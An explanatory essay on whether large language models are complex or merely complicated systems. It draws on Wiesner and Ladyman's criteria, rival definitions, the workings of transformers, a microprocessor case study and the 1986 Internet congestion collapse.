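# Are large language models complex systems? What separates a complex system from a large engineered one

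## What a complex system is and what a language model is

A complex system is one whose collective order arises from many interactions among its parts. Ant colonies, cells, markets and the Earth's climate are standard examples, and complexity scientists look for what they have in common. A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure adjusts those numbers until the network predicts text well. Whether the result is a complex system is disputed. It might instead be what complexity scientists usually call a complicated system, like an airliner or a microprocessor, which has many parts but behaves according to a plan that assigns each part its function.

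Size alone doesn't determine whether a system is complex. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, far more than the number of adjustable values in any language model, yet many complexity scientists would not call still air in a sealed jar a complex system. Nearly everyone in the field counts a honeybee colony as one, though it has only some tens of thousands of members.

The American mathematician Warren Weaver gave the classic account of the difference in his 1948 essay *Science and Complexity*. He wrote that physics before 1900 had mostly dealt with problems of two or a few variables. Statistical methods then made it possible to study problems with millions or billions of variables, which he called disorganised complexity. His example was a huge billiard table with millions of moving balls. Nobody can follow one ball, but a physicist can work out how many balls per second hit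 a given stretch of rail, because the individual irregularities average out. Weaver placed organised complexity between these two kinds of problem, for questions that involve a sizeable number of interrelated factors, such as why an evening primrose opens when it does, or what sets the price of wheat. Averages fail there because the explanation has to cover how the factors depend on one another.

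The field's slogan, "more is different," is the title of a 1972 article in *Science* by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but argued that knowing those laws does not mean one could reconstruct the world from them. Large collections of particles settle into arrangements, such as the regular lattice of a crystal, that the equations for the particles do not single out, and describing each new scale requires new concepts.

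### Five conditions and eight products

Neither essay gives a procedure for deciding whether a disputed system is complex. *Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2020), taken mostly from their book *What Is a Complex System?*, comes closer. Wiesner and Ladyman sort the features that scientists associate with complex systems into conditions, which make complexity possible, and products, which arise from the conditions. They count a system as complex if it meets all five conditions and shows at least one of the eight products.

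| Feature | Role | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Many elements | Condition | The system has enough parts for collective behaviour to appear |
| Many interactions | Condition | The parts affect one another often |
| Disorder | Condition | The interactions are partly random, and nothing coordinates them centrally |
| Feedback | Condition | Earlier interactions among the parts change their later interactions |
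| Openness | Condition | Exchange with the environment keeps the system out of equilibrium |
| Nonlinearity | Product | The response to two inputs together differs from the sum of the responses to each |
| Self-organisation | Product | Order arises from the interactions, and no designer places it there |
| Robustness of order | Product | The system's structure survives disturbances or recovers from them |
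| Nestedness | Product | The system has structure at several scales, one inside another |
| Robustness of function | Product | The system goes on doing its job under disturbance |
| Adaptive behaviour | Product | The system responds to its environment in ways that improve its performance or persistence |
| Modularity | Product | Different parts specialise in different functions, or form distinct clusters |
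| Memory | Product | The system's present state carries information about its past |

"Many" has no fixed threshold. Wiesner and Ladyman note that the number of elements matters most in a fluid, while the number of interactions matters most in a small insect colony.

In this account, nonlinearity and adaptivity are products of complexity, so a system can lack either and still be complex, though popular accounts often treat them as its essence. Adaptive behaviour, robustness of function, modularity and memory occur only in living systems or in systems that have a function, which excludes the universe and most inanimate matter. A language model has a function, so none of the four is ruled out from the start. Scientists use "nonlinearity" for several different things, and not all of them imply complexity. A chaotic pendulum, for example, obeys nonlinear equations but is not a complex system.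 The property that matters for complexity belongs to the whole system, whose parts do something together that differs from the sum of what each does alone.

Some of the features have standard measures. Wiesner and Ladyman measure disorder with the Shannon entropy, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), where P(x) is the probability of event x. It is zero when one event is certain and largest when all events are equally likely. One of their measures of order is the mutual information between two parts, I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). It is zero when the parts vary independently and grows as the state of one part reveals more about that of the other.

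Self-organisation has no measure of this kind, because a number computed from data can show how much order there is but not where the order came from. For example, ants form orderly lanes to a food source with nobody in charge, while shoppers form orderly lines at a supermarket checkout because the shop manages them. The two patterns could score the same, and we can only tell them apart by knowing how each arose.

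Wiesner and Ladyman also distinguish the order *of* a system from the order it *produces*. In a beehive, the division of labour is order of the hive, while the hexagonal honeycomb is order the hive produces. Fluent text is roughly like the honeycomb, in that a language model produces it, so the text's orderliness is not by itself evidence of self-organisation in the model.

An ant colony easily qualifies as a complex system. Its many ants interact by meeting, touching and laying trails of pheromone. Their movements are partly random and no ant directs the rest, so the interactions are disordered in the required sense. There is feedback, because a trail laid by one ant changes where later ants walk, and those ants reinforce the trail. The colony is also open, since it needs food from outside to survive. Given these conditions, it has to show only one of the products of a complex system, and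 the obvious one is self-organisation. Army ants in Panama's Soberania National Park form traffic lanes over long distances, and even make bridges out of their own bodies to avoid congestion. Wiesner and Ladyman describe a simulation in which lanes form even though each ant only follows simple rules of movement, avoids collisions and responds to nearby pheromone. As they point out, a simulation with feedback built into it doesn't measure feedback in the real colony, but it does show that the lanes need no overseer.

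The sealed jar of air, by contrast, has plenty of elements, interactions and disorder. It fails the openness condition because nothing drives it, and it stays in equilibrium once its temperature is even.

### Objections and rival definitions

Two reviewers of the book were not satisfied. The philosopher Henschen (2021), in *Essay Review*, objects that Ladyman and Wiesner never state what would be sufficient for complexity. They hold that complex systems form a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whatever scientists decide, and he argues that anyone who holds this owes both necessary and sufficient conditions. The objection has less force against the article, where "all five conditions and at least one product" does state a sufficient condition. (The book also counts differently. Henschen finds ten features in it, four conditions and six products, because it merges some that the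 article lists separately.)

Henschen's other complaint, that the features are hard to apply, is more serious. He tries them on the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet in which every site on a grid takes one of two values and neighbouring sites tend to agree. Many physicists think it represents complex systems. It has many interacting sites, and it has feedback, because the chance that a site changes depends on the energy of the current arrangement. But at a fixed temperature it can stay in equilibrium, and only an abrupt change of temperature drives it out. It is also unclear whether its order is spontaneous, because that order depends on a temperature set from outside. If the features are hard to apply to a model this simple, they are unlikely to be easy to apply to a neural network.

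The philosopher Kinney, in a review that shares the title of the book, *What Is a Complex System?*, wants a clearer account of which features a complex system must have. He reads the book as treating numerosity, feedback, self-organisation and robustness as necessary, and disorder, nonlinearity and adaptive behaviour as neither necessary nor sufficient. He finds it imprecise about the status of openness, nestedness and memory. His reading is hard to reconcile with a test that requires disorder and openness, so an argument that depends on either is less secure. Kinney suspects that complexity is a cluster concept, with uncontroversial examples such as the beehive but no strict rule of membership. He also raises the possibility that a complex system is, in practice, whatever complexity scientists find interesting enough to study.

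In an earlier essay, published in 2013 with Lambert, Ladyman and Wiesner asked which of the features scientists commonly attribute to complex systems could be used to define them. *What is a Complex System, After All?* (Estrada, 2023) summarises the results. Nonlinearity was neither necessary nor sufficient. Large numbers of parts, the absence of central control, robustness and emergence all seemed necessary, but none was sufficient. Feedback was not sufficient either. The 2013 essay ends by defining a complex system as a set of many elements that interact in a disordered way and so produce robust organisation and memory.

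Estrada's counterexample is a crystal. Molecules in a gas interact in a disordered way and then crystallise. The crystal is robust over a wide range of temperatures, and if it dissolves and forms again, it takes the same shape, which looks like memory. Yet few people would call a crystal a complex system. The later test handles this case better than the 2013 definition because it requires openness, and a finished crystal needs no flow of energy to persist. Wiesner and Ladyman accordingly treat a snowflake as static order that the weather produces.

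Estrada would replace the list rather than repair it. Following the French philosopher Edgar Morin, he calls a system complex when its parts and the whole determine each other's identity. A cat becomes a member of a colony among other cats, a pet in a household and a predator in a food web, and each role exists only through the interactions in that whole. A spark plug, by contrast, is still a spark plug outside an engine. By this definition, engines and aircraft are complicated but not complex. That would settle a contradiction Estrada found in published work, where one source offers the modern aeroplane as a model complex system and another denies that a Boeing jet is one.

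Estrada's proposal is simple, but it depends heavily on what "identity" means. Gas molecules change speed and direction whenever they collide, but Estrada argues that a gas is not complex because they remain molecules. A cat that joins a colony also remains a cat, yet he counts its social role as part of its identity and does not count a molecule's motion as part of the molecule's. The definition itself does not seem to justify this difference. The problem is worse for neural networks, because a single adjustable number among billions has no task apart from the others.

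In *An Investigation Into the Notion of Complex Systems*, Mazzocchi (2025) gives up the search for necessary and sufficient conditions because he thinks complex systems are too varied to fit such a tidy definition. He instead describes a network of types, each with its own combination of properties. A heated fluid that forms stable flow patterns is one type. Living organisms are another, since they also maintain themselves and regulate their own parts. Most types share features such as self-organisation and openness, but he regards these only as a weak common denominator. On his view, it would be more useful to ask which known type a language model resembles, and in what respects, than whether it is a complex system. The drawback is that such a flexible notion rarely rules anything out.

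John Holland, a pioneer of computer programs that imitate evolution, studied a narrower class called complex adaptive systems. These have many components, often called agents, that interact and also adapt or learn. An immune system qualifies, but a heated fluid doesn't, because its molecules don't learn. Applying Holland's definition to language models requires identifying what learns and when.

Wiesner and Ladyman's test has faults, but it is more practical than its rivals because a system that fails does so on a named condition that someone else can check. In the University of Bristol's *Using reason to define a complex system*, Wiesner describes many elements that interact in a disordered way and generate a robust order, with nothing centrally controlling their behavior. The accompanying text contrasts this with a predetermined plan. An ant colony has neither a central controller nor a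 plan, but a language model might lack only the controller, since engineers plan the network's layout and training procedure in detail and leave the content to be learned.

### Emergence and coarse-graining

Most of these definitions rely on emergence, the appearance of system-level properties that the parts lack. A single water molecule, for example, has no temperature or wetness. Authors generally accept such examples but disagree about what else a property needs to count as emergent.

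Some definitions of emergence require surprise. The physicist Nino Boccara, whose textbook Estrada quotes, describes emergence as collective behaviour that is difficult to anticipate from knowledge of the parts. But surprise depends on the observer and fades once somebody finds the explanation. Other definitions require a property to appear suddenly when a gradually changing control variable passes a threshold. Machine-learning researchers often use the word this way, for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have.

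A third sense concerns description. Kinney repeats the book's example of a box of gas, which has about 10²³ degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to describe every particle. A model with three degrees of freedom can still describe the gas as a whole. Replacing many microscopic variables with a few summary variables that still predict behaviour is called coarse-graining. Engineers do this when they compute the flow of water through a pipe from its velocity, pressure and density, without describing individual molecules.

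Some summaries of a system are useless, such as the average of the last digits of all its molecules' speeds. Let x be the full microscopic state now, X the summary computed from it, and X′ the summary a moment later. The coarse-graining is good when X predicts X′ about as well as x does. In information theory terms, the mutual information between X′ and x, given X, is then close to zero. Emergence in this sense depends on which variables carry predictive information, so it can be gradual and unsurprising. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who have proposed five conditions for emergence in language models, also require more than an unexpected jump in performance.

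An experiment from the early 1900s illustrates all of these senses. The French physicist Henri Bénard heated a thin layer of fluid from below. When the temperature difference between bottom and top is small, heat passes upward from molecule to molecule. Above a critical difference, small fluctuations in density grow instead of dying away, and millions of molecules begin to move together in a pattern of hexagonal cells, with hot fluid rising through the centre of each cell and cooler fluid sinking along its walls. The pattern appears abruptly, it surprised those who first saw it, and a handful of large-scale variables describe it.

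Philosophers disagree about whether the pattern is anything more than the molecules. Emergence is weak if the large-scale behaviour follows from the parts and their interactions, even though predicting it may require working through those interactions step by step. It is strong if the whole has causal powers that no account of the parts could explain, even in principle. Mazzocchi describes both readings of Bénard's cells. The philosopher Mark Bedau treats the pattern as an aggregate of molecular behaviour, new only in being hard to predict. Robert Bishop replies that the cells restrict how the molecules can move, and that nobody can properly explain the molecules' behaviour without including that influence.

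Language models run on digital computers, where every step follows from the program, its inputs and any random numbers, and an engineer can in principle log each one. That makes it very difficult to argue for strong emergence, but the test for complexity does not require it. Henschen praises Ladyman and Wiesner for treating emergence simply as the way products arise from conditions. Wiesner and Ladyman also reject the old slogan that the whole exceeds the sum of its parts, arguing that it never does once the interactions are taken into account.

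### How a language model works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and represents each token with a vector of 12,288 numbers.

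Each layer does two things. The first is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. For each token, the layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into weights. In "The keys to the cabinet", attention can move information from "keys" to the position of "cabinet", so that the network gives "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word.

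After attention, the layer runs a small network on each position separately. This network multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. The layer adds the results of attention and of this network to the vector it received, and passes the sum to the next layer. After the last layer, the transformer converts the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The whole computation, from input tokens to next-token probabilities, is called a forward pass.

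The entries of these matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Engineers choose how many there are and how they connect, but not their values. The values start out random, and training sets them.

In the main stage of training, the network predicts each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the average penalty L over a batch of text. The training program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L: θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights, η is the step size and ∇L is the set of slopes that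 backpropagation calculated. The program repeats this many times. Developers usually add further stages, in which the model learns from examples of good answers and from rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in ordinary use.

A trained network outputs only a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, separate software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. The software divides every score by T before applying softmax. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of about 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5, and 0.62 at T = 2. Apart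 from small numerical effects in the hardware, the network gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text, so the variety in a chatbot's answers comes mostly from sampling.

### Four things called "the model"

People use "the model" to mean at least four different systems. Each has its own system boundary, the line between the system and its environment.

| Boundary | Main parts | What changes over time | What lies outside |
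|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Units and layers with fixed weights | Internal values, during one forward pass | Training, sampling, users |
| Training run | Weights and the procedure that updates them | The weights | Engineers, the sources of the text |
| Text-writing loop | Trained network, sampler and the text so far | The text, one token at a time | Users, the earlier training |
| Population | Many writing loops that exchange messages | Messages and any shared records | Whoever set the population up |

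The observer partly decides where to draw a system's boundary, and Mazzocchi argues that this is especially true of complex systems. In an example he takes from Bishop, the heated plate is a natural boundary in a mathematical model of Bénard's experiment, and the physicist fixes its temperature. A meteorologist who applies the same fluid equations to the weather has no such boundary, so it is not obvious which influences belong to the system.

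The choice of boundary can change the answer to almost every item in Wiesner and Ladyman's test. A forward pass has no feedback, because information moves only up through the layers. In the writing loop, each token the sampler picks returns as input and affects all later tokens. Training also has feedback, since each update to the weights alters the errors that determine the next update. Disorder depends on the boundary too, because the random choice of a token happens outside the trained network but inside the loop. A user's message is an outside influence on a single chatbot, but it is an interaction between parts when the system is a population that includes the user. Two people who disagree about whether a language model has feedback may both be right about different systems, so they need to agree on a boundary before applying the test.

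## A microprocessor with billions of parts built to a plan

Rubin, a graphics processor that NVIDIA announced in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors, nearly twice the number of weights in GPT-3. NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* gives the count and describes the layout. Two pieces of silicon share a package and together hold 224 processing units called streaming multiprocessors and 896 smaller circuits for multiplying matrices. A full rack of the company's new chips has 220 trillion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). If such a chip is merely complicated rather than complex, the reason can't be that it has too few parts.

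A microprocessor fails Wiesner and Ladyman's test for a complex system only because it lacks disorder. Its transistors interact constantly, stored results change later operations, and a power supply keeps it out of equilibrium. It also has memory and modularity, two of the products of complexity. But clock signals coordinate its parts, and engineers work hard to keep randomness out. Kinney doesn't read disorder as a necessary feature, so a firmer reason for excluding the chip would help.

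### Complicated and complex

*Complex systems and networks* (Amaral and Ottino, 2004) compares a Boeing 747-400 with a flock of migrating geese. The aircraft has about 3 million parts, not counting fasteners, and each has a strictly defined role. A defect in one critical part can halt the whole system, so engineers install several copies of it. The flock has far fewer members, all much alike, but Amaral and Ottino classify the flock as complex and the aircraft as complicated, because they consider adaptability the key characteristic of a complex system. The geese adjust their formation without a leader, and another bird soon replaces the one at the front. No single goose is essential, because any of them can change roles.

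Ottino makes a similar argument in *Engineering complex systems*, a 2004 essay in *Nature*. His example is a Patek Philippe watch with about a thousand parts. A watchmaker can understand each part on its own and reassemble the watch from them. Ottino writes that complicated systems do not adapt, and that a design stops adapting once it is finished. He allows that engineers have produced complex systems, such as the web, whose connections nobody planned.

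His rule about adaptation is too strong for a modern processor. Vera, the general-purpose processor that NVIDIA describes in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, uses branch prediction, a standard technique in which circuits record which way a program's recent decisions went and use the record to guess the next one. Correct guesses make the processor run faster, so it adapts in a modest sense to whatever program it is running. It differs greatly from the geese in where the adaptation came from, because engineers specified in advance what could change and how.

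### From transistor to instruction set

A processor's plan has several levels. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes them in the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The lowest level is the transistor, a switch with three terminals. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two.

A few transistors make a logic gate, a circuit whose inputs and output each count as 0 or 1. In a NAND gate like those in the 6502, two transistors are connected in series between the output and ground. When both inputs are 1, both transistors conduct and the output falls to 0. Otherwise, at least one of them blocks the path to ground, and a third transistor holds the output at 1.

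Gates in turn make adders. A one-bit adder takes one bit from each of two numbers and a carry from the column to its right. Its sum is 1 if an odd number of these three inputs are 1, and it carries a 1 if at least two of them are. A row of these adders works like addition on paper. When it adds 3 (0011 in binary) and 1 (0001), the rightmost column gives 0 and carries 1, the next column does the same, and the third gives 1. The result is 0100, which is 4.

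The adders are inside the arithmetic logic unit. They work on numbers held in registers, small stores that hold one number each. When the processor reads an instruction to add the numbers in two registers, a decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals that switch on the right circuits, and the result goes to a register or to memory. The instruction set lists all the instructions the processor can carry out and what each one does.

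Each level has a specification of which outputs follow from which inputs, and anyone working on the level above can ignore the rest. The designer of an adder needs the gate's table of inputs and outputs but not its voltages, and a programmer needs neither. NVIDIA designed Vera's cores itself, but major versions of the Linux operating system run on them unmodified because the cores follow an instruction set from the firm Arm.

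This is a kind of coarse-graining. Physicists had to discover which summary variables work for a gas, but chip designers decide in advance that only 0 and 1 will matter. They then build gates that push every voltage towards one of two levels, so small variations die out.

Nonlinearity can't distinguish complex systems from complicated ones, because a logic gate is already nonlinear. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so AND(1,0) + AND(0,1) = 0, while AND(1,1) = 1. Nonlinearity in the system as a whole doesn't distinguish them either, because a few dozen connected gates can add two eight-bit numbers, which no single gate can do.

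### Modules with and without a designer

Nobody could design billions of transistors at once, so engineers divide the work into modules. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon thought that natural systems have modules too. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its modules are strong and those between modules are weak but not negligible.

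He illustrates this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. It is large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, small for cubicles on either side of a room's wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, each room is nearly uniform after a few hours, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

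Simon concludes from this that over short periods each module behaves almost independently of the others, and over long periods it depends only on their aggregate behavior. Once the temperature has evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures.

A processor only partly matches this picture. Its connections are denser within modules than between them, but each module depends on the exact bits it receives from the others, whereas one room affects another through an aggregate, its average temperature. A single wrong bit can ruin a calculation. The modules are separable because engineers have specified everything that passes between them, even where its effects are large.

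Modules also don't require a designer. Simon imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have a thousand parts each. Hora builds his in stable groups of ten, so when the phone rings he loses only the subassembly he is working on, while Tempus loses his whole unfinished watch. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which doesn't affect the argument. In his view, complex forms likewise have time to evolve if they can be reached through stable intermediate stages, and mostly don't otherwise. He also finds near-decomposability in molecules, companies and economies.

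### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

Because people already know how the 6502 works, Jonas and Kording could use it to test whether the methods of neuroscience would discover how it works. A team called Visual6502 had removed the casing from some of these chips with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor at every moment and is accurate enough to run Atari games. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* for ten seconds each, and treated the games as if they were three behaviours of one animal.

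Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each into its "on" state, and checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

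No transistor in the 6502 is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call any of the 186 a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The transistors belong to circuits such as adders, and the games presumably differ in which circuits they need while starting up.

Other methods misled in similar ways. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though Jonas and Kording knew that none of them directly controlled it. A statistical test of how regions influence each other correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A technique that reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying signals did identify the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods recovered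 the basic cycle in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

Jonas and Kording averaged the transistor switching over small regions of the 6502 and measured how strong the fluctuations were at each frequency. The strength roughly followed a power law, meaning it varied as a fixed power of the frequency. Researchers often treat this pattern in brain recordings as a strong sign of self-organised criticality, where a system reaches the edge of a phase transition without outside tuning. The 6502 produced the pattern even though a small team designed it over a few years, so a power law alone doesn't show that a system organised itself.

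Jonas and Kording blame the experiments and the methods. Each game used many circuits at once, so disabling transistors would have revealed more if the processor had been repeating one known operation. The technique that found six signals assumed that signals combine linearly, but transistors combine them nonlinearly. None of the methods searched for a hierarchy of modules, though someone who already suspected that the chip contained adders could have looked for them.

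The failure is therefore poor evidence that the processor is complex. Undergraduates learn how processors work from diagrams, and could study this chip the same way, even though statistical methods failed to explain it. How hard it is to understand depends on what information the investigator has. Still, some systems may be hard to understand because of how they are organised. Simon suggests that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape our understanding, since we could not ignore the details of how their parts interact. Nobody knows which explanation is right for the brain. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that we don't know whether a hierarchical structure can summarise the brain, as one can a microprocessor. Difficulty in interpreting a neural network doesn't by itself show whether the network lacks modules or researchers haven't yet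 found the right way to look for them.

### The screening-off objection

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, agree that emergence requires a good summary description, but point out that every engineered system needs one too, so having one isn't enough to show emergence. People can rely on an engineered system only if it screens off irrelevant microscopic detail, meaning that its large-scale variables are enough to predict what it does next.

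In the 6502 microprocessor, the contents of the registers and memory at one clock tick, together with any signals from outside, determine their contents at the next. Knowing the exact voltages does not improve the prediction. The registers and memory are therefore an excellent coarse-graining by the mutual-information measure, yet people rarely call the processor's arithmetic emergent.

Krakauer and colleagues explain this by saying that engineers design or train such systems to produce a target behaviour. They contrast this with quartz, which produces a voltage when squeezed. This property arises from the collective arrangement of silicon and oxygen atoms, and was never a target of design, learning or selection. Although they group training with design, they accept that learned systems can have emergent properties. They ask anyone who claims such a property to describe both the large-scale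 property and the local mechanisms that produce it.

However, whether something was a target seems too crude a test. Manufacturers now grow quartz crystals for clocks because of this electrical property, but the property is still a product of the atoms. It matters more whether the designers had to work out the mechanism themselves, as they did for the adder but not for the crystal, which they only had to grow.

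### Where the line could fall

The clearest reason to call a processor complicated is therefore that its order came from a plan. Engineers wrote down what each circuit should do and arranged transistors to do it. In a chip as large as Rubin, software does most of the arranging, but it works from the engineers' description of the circuits. The disadvantage of this criterion is that it requires knowing the system's history, as with the lanes of ants and the lines of shoppers. It is also hard to apply when engineers specify only a goal and leave an automatic procedure to find the mechanism, as they do with language models.

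Another possible difference is whether each part has an assigned function. Each transistor in the 6502 has one, whether or not a game can run without it. Rubin is a less clear case because its streaming multiprocessors are largely interchangeable and can take on different work at different times, rather like the geese. But NVIDIA built in a circuit, the GigaThread Engine, to coordinate the work, while the geese have no coordinator. Changing roles are evidence of complexity only if interactions among the parts determine who does what.

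Decomposability is less useful. Amaral and Lee (2006) rely on it in *Engineering Complex Systems*, arguing that engineers can split a flight to Mars into separate problems, such as radiation and landing, and then combine the solutions. A colony would need an ecosystem to supply food and oxygen, and they hold that an ecosystem exists only as a whole. They cite Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building where eight people tried to live on what they grew and recycled from 1991 to 1993. Crop yields were low, and the oxygen supply fell by a quarter. But Simon's examples show that many systems nobody designed also divide into modules, at least approximately. So a system that can't be taken apart is less likely to be merely complicated, but one that can be taken apart might be of either kind.

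Finally, a complicated system should be predictable from its plan. The 6502 is, since a simulation built from its wiring can run the games. If a processor departs from its specification, engineers conclude that it is faulty, whereas a biologist whose model of an ant colony fails has to change the model. But the chip's plan specifies what each instruction does, not which program someone will run, and a program might simulate ants that form lanes no programmer specified. When Rubin runs a language model, Rubin's specification determines the result of each multiplication but doesn't explain why the model ranks one next word above another.

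## The Internet, engineered in its parts but not as a whole

The Internet carries data in packets, small blocks labelled with their destination address. Routers, the machines at the network's junctions, forward each packet towards its destination and hold it in a queue when the outgoing link is busy. Engineers designed the routers, the cables and the protocols, which are the rules the machines follow when they exchange data. But nobody designed the whole network. Thousands of companies, universities and other organisations run their own parts of it and decide whom to connect to. The Internet is therefore a good test of whether a system made entirely of planned parts can be complex.

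### The collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the rate at which data travelled from Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory to the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. At the lower rate, a 512-byte packet takes more than a minute and a half to arrive. The Internet had only about 10,000 users then, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes this as the first in a series of "congestion collapses" and explains how they happened.

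The trouble came from TCP, the protocol that makes sure data arrives complete. The receiving computer returns acknowledgements for the packets that reach it. If an acknowledgement hasn't come back when a timer runs out, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. The official specification suggested setting the timer to 2R, where R was a running average of the round-trip time. After each new measurement M, the sender updated R with R ← 0.9R + 0.1M.

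That wait is too short on a busy network. If ρ is the share of capacity in use, the round-trip time and its variation both grow like 1/(1 − ρ). At 75% of capacity, Jacobson expected round-trip times to vary by a factor of sixteen. He calculated that the suggested timer could handle loads of at most 30%.

Above that level, a rise in traffic lengthens the queues, and acknowledgements come back late. Timers run out for packets that are only waiting in a queue, so the senders transmit copies of them. The copies join the same queues and delay everyone's packets further, which makes more timers run out. Eventually the queues overflow and routers discard packets, which the senders also have to resend. The links are full, but much of what they carry is duplicates. Jacobson recorded one connection that used only 35% of the bandwidth available to it, because it sent almost everything at least twice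 and some of the data five times.

He modelled the queue with the equation Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁. Here Lᵢ is the average queue length in one short interval, N is newly arriving traffic, and γ measures the effect of traffic left over from the previous interval, including the needless copies. If N is 10 packets and γ is 0.5, the queue settles at 20 packets. If γ is 0.9, it settles at 100, and if γ is above 1, it grows exponentially. Since γ is near zero on a quiet network and large on a congested one, a modest increase in traffic can make a stable queue start growing exponentially.

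Jacobson found that Berkeley's version of TCP was making the congestion worse, but a computer that followed the specification's advice exactly would have done so too. Resending a missing packet is sensible for one computer on a quiet network. The network collapsed only when many computers did this over the same links.

### A repair with no controller

Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels repaired the network by changing the software in the sending computers. They first gave TCP a better timer, which tracked how much the round-trip time varied as well as its average. If the timer ran out before an acknowledgment arrived, the sender could now be fairly sure that the packet was lost. Damage in transit destroyed fewer than 1% of packets on most paths, so a lost packet nearly always meant that a queue somewhere had overflowed.

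Each sender could therefore use its own losses as a signal of congestion. TCP already had a limit, called the window, on how many unacknowledged packets a sender could have in transit. Under the new rule, the sender halves its window w when a packet is lost and adds 1/w to it for each acknowledgement. With a window of eight packets, the sender receives about eight acknowledgements per round trip, so the window grows by about one packet in that time. Under a separate rule, slow start, a new connection begins with a window of one packet and builds up from there.

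Senders must cut their rate steeply because queues in a congested network grow exponentially, and the rate has to fall at least as fast. They must raise it gradually because a network fills up easily and recovers slowly. They also have to keep testing for spare capacity, since routers keep no record of individual connections and cannot signal that another sender has stopped transmitting.

Jacobson tested the repair with four simultaneous transfers from the laboratory to the university over a single link. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, and one transfer got about a twelfth of its fair share. With the new software, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the transfers used the whole link. They still didn't share it equally, and Jacobson thought only the routers, where transfers meet, had enough information to enforce fairness. ESnet says his solution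 is still in use. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes versions that respond to rising delay before any packet is lost, starting with TCP Vegas in 1994.

This is feedback without central control. One sender's packets lengthen a queue, the queue overflows, and the losses change how fast other senders transmit. A pheromone trail likewise lets individuals affect one another without a supervisor. The Internet also meets Wiesner and Ladyman's other conditions for complexity. It has many computers that constantly exchange packets, nothing schedules their transmissions, and electricity and users' requests keep it out of equilibrium. It shows at least two products of complexity, since it adapts to its load and keeps working when parts fail.

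Whether it organises itself is harder to say. Jacobson chose the rule for its collective effect, whereas nobody gave ants their rules so that lanes would form. But he did not decide how much of the link each transfer would get, and he could not always predict it. During his test, most of one transfer's bandwidth suddenly shifted to two others, which he and a colleague hoped to study. The collapse is stronger evidence of complexity than the repair, because it was large-scale behaviour that no designer had wanted.

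### How far engineers can divide the work

In *About engineering complex systems*, the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam (2005) argues that collective effects of this kind limit what planning can achieve. He says that when components depend heavily on each other, a design can be divided among separate teams only up to a point, because the teams have too much to communicate. For many highly complex systems, he would replace extensive planning with a process closer to evolution or a market, in which several designs are tried in actual use and compete for adoption.

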